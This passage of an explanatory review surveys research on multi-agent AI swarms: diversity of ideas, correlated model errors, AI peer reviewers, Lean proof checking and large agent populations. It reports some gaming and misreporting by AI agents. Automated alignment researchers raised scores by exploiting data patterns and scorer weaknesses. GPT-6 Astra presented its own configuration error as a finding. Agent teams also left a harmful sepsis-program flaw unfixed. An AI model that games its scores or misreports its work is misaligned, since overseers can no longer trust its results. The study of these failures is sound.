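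Changing how agents communicated did help. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's began with the most variety. When agents split into subgroups, they criticized each other's ideas more and recovered some variety midway through the discussion. Psychologists recommend similar arrangements for human groups. But the benefits depended on the model. Subgroups appeared to reduce variety for one reasoning model, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed similar to one another under every arrangement that Chen and colleagues tried.

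### Nine automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues could not tell whether a more varied group would have discovered more, because their agents never carried out the research they proposed. Anthropic ran an experiment in which agents did. It concerned a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weak one. The strong model scores 0 if it does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

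In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents invented methods, ran experiments, submitted predictions for scoring, and shared findings and code on a forum. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a score of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The gap is large, but the humans were not trying to invent new methods, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

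In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each of the nine agents had a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weight of different training examples. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without starting directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They improved more slowly than the agents with starting directions and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human score.

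To measure this collapse, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. For nine agents, the entropy is 3.17 bits if each works on a different family, and zero if all work on the same one. If five work on self-training and the other four each work on a different family, it is 1.88 bits, the same as for 3.7 equally popular families. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team with them.

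This supports the view that variety speeds up research, but it doesn't isolate variety as the cause. The starting directions came from people who knew the field, so the agents got good advice as well as different tasks. A better comparison would have given all nine agents the same full list of directions. Wen and colleagues also compared only one team of each kind, and Cai and colleagues found that luck can make a large difference between runs. The source of the suggestions seems to matter too. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, many were about self-training and the agents made much less progress.

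The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as exploiting accidental patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results. A wider search will probably find more loopholes as well as more good methods, so varied agents may need closer supervision than uniform ones.

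The honest methods didn't always work outside the original experiment. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems that the agents had not worked on. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on programming. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only this one. Still, all nine agents had been trying to raise the same score on the same data with the same small models, so they could all come to rely on peculiarities of the test despite their different starting directions.

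### Early agreement that succeeded

Convergence doesn't always prevent success. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small language model that could only continue text and asked them to train it into a capable assistant. The agents shared their notes, results and trained models for 104 hours. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked solutions as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training set. The agents later tried two alternatives but dropped each after a single round of experiments.

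The team's model nevertheless scored 48.2 on tests the agents had never seen, against 47.9 for the version released by the company that made the original model. Sharing contributed to this result. On the tests used during development, the best model trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and averaging the internal settings of several agents' models raised the score to 65.5. Agents that followed the same general approach had therefore still learned somewhat different things.

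The agents' success doesn't show that they chose the best data. They never compared two data sources with everything else held constant, so an alternative may have lost because they had spent less time adapting their methods to it. A version that the company had trained for longer reasoning scored 63.0 on the unseen tests, so much better results were possible for a model of this size. But the company could use larger models to teach the small one, and the agents couldn't. Zhou and colleagues think the clearest limit on the agents' research was the small number of ideas they tried.

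### When every agent makes the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more examples of copies behaving alike when they don't have to. Of 30 agents that began building a computer game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws realistic light or one that translates its own code. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

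Identical choices can do damage when agents depend on a common resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all checked on their jobs many times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that share a laboratory or computers could block one another in the same way. Anthropic expects less conformity outside such experiments, where agents will have different histories and often run on different models.

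Communication can also help agents to specialize. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They built their own tools, concentrated on different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Only nine of those 21 were flaws that the forum group had missed, though Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common. About half of the forum group's flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been looking, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the area that both groups searched. The forum group's main advantage was therefore that it could choose where to search.

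### What measures of variety leave out

Each of these studies measures variety differently. Tang and Yang's distances depend on what a text is about, so two proposals to use one method on two diseases may look further apart than two opposed explanations of one disease. Wen and colleagues' entropy measure does not capture differences within a family of methods and treats all families as equally distinct. Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison gives the same weight to a minor control variable as to the choice of outcome. Chen and colleagues checked their measure against five experts' judgments of which proposals were more diverse, and it matched them 87% of the time. It is therefore a good measure of apparent difference, but the experts did not judge whether the differences were worth having.

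None of the measures detects an assumption that different approaches share. A thousand different analyses of one survey are all subject to the survey's faults, and nine families of training methods can all depend on the same flawed labels.

More variety also doesn't guarantee better ideas. Tang and Yang estimated the likely impact of each idea from the citations of the human papers closest to it. GPT-5.4's ideas were the least varied of the five models' but had the highest estimated impact, about equal to that of later human papers. The estimate is crude, since the same method predicts the citations of real papers only weakly (a correlation of about 0.16). But it is quite possible that a strong model's ideas are less varied because it leaves out bad ones.

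The timing of variety seems to matter more than the total. In the game run by He and colleagues, agents that started at random ended as close together as those that started at the center, but they earned more because they had looked in more places first. Cai and colleagues' method repeatedly spreads the search out and then narrows it to one candidate. Both fit the idea of transient diversity. A single score for variety can't show whether a group tested its alternatives properly before it agreed. To judge this for Zhou and colleagues' team, one would need to know how good the two abandoned alternatives could have become with as much work as the favorite received.

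## Experiments on how well AI agents catch errors

An agent's mistakes do less harm if another agent catches them. A copy of the same model may be a poor checker, because it is likely to make the same mistake. A different model might do better, so researchers have measured how much models differ in the mistakes they make.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In the other collection, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time,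 compared with 13% for random choices.

Overall agreement would be a misleading measure, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how to correct for this. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Let c be the share of questions on which the results actually match, and e the share expected by chance. The models' similarity is then

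k = (c − e)/(1 − e).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A k of 0 means their errors overlap no more than those of independent models, and a k of 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

This version counts two different wrong answers as a match, so Goel and colleagues compare which options the models choose. If each question has m options and the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent models would choose the same option with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1). For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with ten options, this is 0.644. If they choose the same option 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident answer.

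Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. In the other collection, a shared company or a shared architecture each added about seven points, and higher accuracy added five. An operator who builds a swarm from each company's best model may therefore get less variety than expected.

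Some of this trend may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. If 3% of the keys are wrong, they account for up to 6% of the errors of a model that scores 50%, and up to 30% of the errors of a model that scores 90%. The correction for chance also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but even people who had never met would often choose the same wrong answer to a trick question.

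Correlated errors limit the accuracy of a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models would be right 95% of the time even if each model was right only 70% of the time.

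Models share mistakes in research calculations too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, each built on a different model, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, two agents used the published five-dimensional formulas. Without it, three agents computed lengths where the problem called for areas. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access. No other agent solved the one it missed, so pooling all five would not have solved any more problems.

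### AI reviewers and planted errors

Reviewing a paper is harder than answering a question in one respect, because the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. They ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor mathematical term, to blatant, such as impossible units. AI judges then decided whether each review had mentioned the planted errors.

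Some reviewers got a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code could also run programs and look up papers. Zubeldia and colleagues built the Skepthical system from several companies' models.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
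| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Claude Code found twice as many errors in the astrophysics papers when it had detailed instructions as it did after the one-sentence request. After the short request, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts to check the calculations. The detailed instructions asked for that checking, and it wrote 21 scripts.

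Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code didn't look up any of the cited papers. Skepthical always retrieves them, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned that literature well. The rest of Skepthical's elaborate design seems to add little. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical.

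To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review the original papers. Two small models trained specially for reviewing did badly on this measure and also found almost no planted errors. For every other system, fewer than 9% of complaints in astrophysics were clearly false. In machine learning, the rate was higher for the three models with detailed instructions and no tools, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

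The true rates could be higher. The calculation leaves out vague complaints, doesn't count ambiguous ones as false, and relies largely on judges from the same companies as the reviewers. A component of Skepthical judged the complaints about mathematics, which may have favored Skepthical. A person checked the judges' work on only one paper, and only for the planted errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting information. The scores therefore depend on how hard the errors were as well as on how good the reviewers were.

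*ProReviewer* (2026) reports much lower rates for 115 papers that each had one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of these errors. The systems ran on open models, some of them small, and often missed inconsistent numbers and mistaken causal claims. An error counted as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the review.

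In the *BMJ* experiment, human reviewers found roughly 30% of the planted major errors. The better AI reviewers found more than twice that share in Zubeldia and colleagues' test and in Litvak's. These rates are not directly comparable, because neither AI study gave its papers to human reviewers and the errors differed in kind, from flaws in a clinical trial to altered digits. Better models have come out since both AI studies, so the best current systems probably find more.

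### Pooling the reviews

Mixing models added little variety to research ideas, but it helped with reviewing. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

The systems were still far from independent. Eleven independent reviewers with the same individual scores would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them, but these systems all missed the same seven. Litvak had made each of those seven by deleting something. One paper, for instance, no longer stated that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A reviewer has to know what should be in a paper to notice that it is missing, so a checklist of what every paper must report would probably help more than a twelfth reviewer.

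Pooling answers also creates the work of sorting them. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made about 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false. As in the test on Colombian law, the group had more right answers than its best member, but someone still had to pick them out from the rest.

### Models that judge their own work

The operator of a swarm might leave this sorting to an AI judge. Kim and colleagues show that a judge with no answer key can go wrong by marking answers as correct when they match the ones it would have given. It gives weaker models credit for mistakes that it shares, and it marks down stronger models where they are right and it is wrong, so a swarm that relied on it could reject its best results.

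The bias extends to other models that resemble the judge. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%. The Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own output and were sometimes more biased.

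Agents can also mistake their own errors for discoveries, as the research group Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the report might not notice the mistake, since the 22% was correct and only the explanation was wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees in a later round of these tests. In a separate Epoch test, agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*,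 found that the best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and they warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

### Repeating published work

A checker can repeat the work instead of trusting the report. The coding agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study could reproduce published figures from the original code, but rarely from a written description. *PHYRD* (2026) sets a similar task in theoretical physics. Models have to derive a published formula without seeing the paper, and a correct formula counts only if the derivation supports it. Other tasks change a condition of the original problem, and the model has to work out whether the published relationships still hold.

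Replication requires new evidence, which an agent can produce alone if the experiment runs on a computer, for example by training a model again on fresh data. Psychology experiments need volunteers and drug studies need a laboratory, so agents can't speed up their replication nearly as much.

Repeating a calculation can expose errors in human work. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these, the agent's answers proved right. People had rechecked the solutions because the agent reached different results, not because it pointed out the errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, near-unanimous disagreement with the answer key exposed the flawed test questions in the same way.

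GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average, so journals could use this method to recheck calculations routinely. But it can't reveal an error that the agent and the expert both make, because their answers then match. Some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can check a proof completely. A mathematician or an agent can write definitions, a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language and widely used proof assistant. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and results already accepted by Lean, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

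Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how. Ten thousand copies of one model may all miss the same errors, but the kernel will reject any invalid step. A swarm that writes its proofs in Lean therefore doesn't need varied referees to confirm that they are valid. Chandra and colleagues mention two important problems that AI agents have solved, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and a conjecture about percolation, the study of connected clusters in random networks. Both solutions have formal proofs.

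A fault in Lean's kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof, so its developers keep it small, and other programmers have written independent checkers. An author might also add an unjustified assumption or leave a gap in the proof, but Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on.

A greater risk is that the formal theorem is not the one people had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without allowing for this may state a different theorem, perhaps a much easier one. A theorem can also be empty. Any claim is true of every whole number that is both greater than 7 and less than 5, because there are none. The kernel would accept correct proofs of such theorems, since they are true as written.

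Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. If a model translates a problem into Lean and a copy of it confirms the translation, both may misread the problem in the same way. This check is still much less work than refereeing the whole proof, since it covers only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. In OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean's kernel can confirm the theorem, but mathematicians have to judge how interesting the case with that force is. Chandra and colleagues doubt that agents can make such judgments well yet. In their experience, agents that have to think of new problems focus too much on details that a person might find uninteresting.

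Empirical science has no equivalent of the kernel. Software can rerun an analysis and check the arithmetic, but it can't determine from the data file whether the instrument worked or the volunteers answered honestly. A drug trial's conclusion could be wrong because a nurse mixed up two sets of samples, even if every inference in the trial was valid.

### Evidence that agents get from one another

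Agents that work together on empirical questions have to rely on one another's reports. In Zollman's simulations, scientists accept every report they receive. Anthropic tested whether agents notice when a source is lying. In each run, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each described part of the situation, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The agent got no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

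Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. A single lying source is easier to detect than a fault that all the sources share.

Anthropic also tested whether groups use evidence that only one member has. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but individual agents knew other facts that should have made the better one the clear choice. Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups built on other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could understand the evidence but often failed to use it as a group.

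Human groups have the same weakness, and they tend to discuss mostly what everyone already knows. In a research swarm, the only agent with a result that contradicts the favored theory might not mention it or might give way to the majority. If one agent can read all the evidence, the operator would do better to give it all to that agent than to split it among several agents and have them discuss it.

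Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting can't solve both problems, because an agent quicker to suspect a liar is also quicker to dismiss a lone dissenter who is right. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model with better judgment can apparently avoid much of this trade-off.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team may not look for errors at all. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

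With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most five for the remaining two. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the records of each run. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

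Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. The gap shrank to 18 points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, to 17 when they also adjusted for whether one had noticed the harm, and to 4 when they added whether one had tried to fix it. Failure to act on problems therefore seems to explain more of the gap than failure to notice them. But the model that judged the records had information about how each run turned out, which may have influenced its judgments.

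Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. Instructing the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program helped little. The reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code, so a different model might have objected more often. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't work reliably either.

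Making one agent responsible helped most. In teams where the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, the programs caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than those of ordinary teams. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. This combination was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, although the gaps there were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them.

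These tasks differ from research because a program that misses patients to save money results from a choice between goals, not a factual mistake. But a swarm that divides one study among many agents could fail in a similar way. Every agent might check its own part while none checks whether the parts support the conclusion. The operator could make one agent responsible for rerunning the finished study from the raw data and authorize it to correct any part.

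## Reports from working populations of research agents

Between August and October 2026, four groups of developers described populations of agents they had put to work on research or similar tasks. The populations ranged from six agents to about ten thousand. Some developers assigned the work directly, while others let agents choose it or compete for computing time, so the reports bear on whether agents need a substitute for credit in order to spread out across problems. None of the reports cleanly separates the effects of the organization from those of the models.

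### OpenAI's ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the smooth motion of an idealized fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem statement accepts four answers. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts, and C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Each agent could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with its group.

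The effort began on September 1 and at first covered every open Millennium Prize problem (a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize), along with some easier ones. On one of the easier problems, nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and guide further work with them. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance proved versions C and D, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

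OpenAI deliberately made the variety temporary by separating the groups and later merging their ideas. Testing whether this helped would require groups that continued without the merged ideas. OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training partway through, which could explain some of the success.

The same number of agents might have succeeded without communicating. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), or about 13 million tokens each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October, and estimated very roughly that each had used 1 million to 20 million tokens. Almost all of those results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI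 Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each Navier–Stokes agent thus wrote about as much as one agent normally writes when it solves an open problem by itself. The 130 billion tokens would have been enough for 6,500 to 130,000 separate attempts, but nobody has reported trying that.

Some problems may need more than a single agent. The October release included a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and OpenAI said that its standard procedure did not produce this result. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing.

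The approach that solved Navier–Stokes grew out of unorthodox work by two human mathematicians. Since 2013, most researchers had looked for breakdowns by simulating fluids on computers and then proving that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents supplied the missing step. Like du Toit with continental drift, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept an unpopular approach alive until others could complete it. The swarm's success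 therefore depended partly on the variety of human research, and it is unclear how the swarm would have done if the literature had contained only the dominant method.

### Labs that compete for computing time

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, where lead agents propose their own work instead of having it assigned. A human "mayor" announces calls for proposals, each with a brief, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs receive them. The labs have a few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators. Each principal investigator in an invited lab writes either a proposal or an argument against doing the work. Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals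 get computing time, and each successful principal investigator directs about a hundred agents. Some ten thousand agents have done research in the city so far.

Asaria and colleagues base the principal investigators' different roles on Weisberg and Muldoon's model. Mavericks propose risky projects, followers extend work that already shows results, and skeptics propose replications and tests of other labs' claims. Skeptics compete for the same computing time as the other investigators and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. A replication can therefore win computing time whatever it finds. This was rarely true when human psychologists tried to publish replications.

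Despite these roles, the labs soon took up the same topic. The mayor's first calls asked for better methods of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and named no technique. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study "growth", in which a large model starts from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch, and the city's work converged on it. The mayor then wrote each new call in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed too. A later call with no set direction produced unrelated topics, which suggests that the calls caused some of the narrowing. Growth may well have been the best choice, but to find out, the mayor would have had to fund a few rival techniques for equally long.

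The checking is more impressive. An early study found that growing a large model from a small trained one gave a small advantage, but left open whether to count the computation used to train the small model. A lab that had taken no part in that study proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count all the computation, and it found an advantage more than twice as large. The grown model predicted text clearly better than one trained from scratch, and reached that quality with about 30% less computation. The lab trained three models from scratch, and they differed by almost a hundredth of the gap between them and the grown model, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. But all the runs used the same data and code, so a fault in either would have affected all of them.

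Other labs then tested the claim without contacting each other, and their answers disagreed. The mayor has opened a call to settle the matter. The disagreement suggests some independence, because Danchev and colleagues found that studies of drugs and genes seldom contradict each other when they share authors or methods. But the labs were less independent than they looked, because they all ran on the same computing system. One agent saw another lab's experiment in a list of running jobs, mistook it for its own earlier work, and cited its results. If that happened during a replication, a single experiment could be counted as two.

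The judges may also share blind spots. Asaria and colleagues regard three personas as a minimum and compare a uniform panel to one drawn from a single school. The judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges did, either because few proposals were bold or because it was too harsh. A penalty that was the same for every proposal wouldn't change their ranking, so it matters more whether this judge can tell a bold proposal from a cautious one.

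Asaria and colleagues plan to compare Research City with a swarm and a central planner, giving all three the same calls and computing budget, but they have not yet done so. They hypothesize that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem, whereas the city only had to fund the lab that noticed it. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget.

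### Six agents held to their own plans

Station is much smaller, and its agents choose their own research directions. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung ran it with three agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A new agent works alone for its first 20 rounds. After that, it can write to the others and read their papers. A reviewer agent must accept each paper before it enters the shared archive. Each agent commits to a direction for at least 60 rounds. A supervisor agent refuses almost every request to change direction early, and may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 rounds, the agents must criticize their own work as an outside expert would.

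Du and Chung gave agents the research questions from three recent machine-learning papers, without the answers or web access. They divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve items and counted how many appeared, with evidence, in the agents' final reports. They gave the same tasks to Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one root agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, which a central program steers through a tree of experiments. Both systems had at least as much time to run experiments as the first agents.

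| Share of withheld findings recovered | Station, full run | Station, first third of run | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing program plans | 75.8% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How networks remember over time | 41.9% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

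GPT-5.5 did the grading, and it agreed with an author of one of the original papers on 64 of 66 sampled items. Station's advantage doesn't come from writing more. On the planning task, the first third of a Station run used about as many tokens as a whole Codex run. Codex did have instructions for its root agent to explore by maintaining diverse approaches, keeping agents independent early on, and redirecting any that converged. On the planning task, the centrally organized systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to measure early on, which spoiled the later steps.

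Du and Chung decline to conclude that independent agents do better research than managed ones. Station mixes models from three developers, while each run of the other systems relied on one, and the systems' working methods differ in many other ways. When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the periodic self-criticism, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This substantial drop accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between Station and Codex. Running Station with six copies of one model would show how much of the rest comes from mixing models.

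Station's agents also made the same mistake as human scientists. In a separate project, they studied how one language model can pass a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. They found that the trait passed on best when the adjustable part of the model was intermediate in size. Todd Nief and colleagues had independently found the same pattern. Lawrence Feng later showed that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned separately for each size, so both groups had mistaken an effect of their training settings for a general pattern.

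The score counts only what is in the original papers, so other discoveries don't raise it, though there may have been few of them. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, one group of agents worked alone and another group of 45 shared a forum. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, partly because the agents working alone had to stay in each project's core code, while the forum agents could look anywhere. The forum agents all started from the same prompt, so their specialties emerged as they worked. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

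The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both searches missed. The forum group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. About half of the group's 266 finds were in the core code. If those were also 57% of all the flaws there, the core code contains about 233 flaws, and both searches missed about 90 of them. The true number is probably higher, because the agents in both searches ran on the same model and would tend to overlook the same flaws.

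A fair comparison would let the separate agents search everywhere and give them as much computation as the forum group. It would also use the same model for both, since a forum group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Assigning agents or rewarding them

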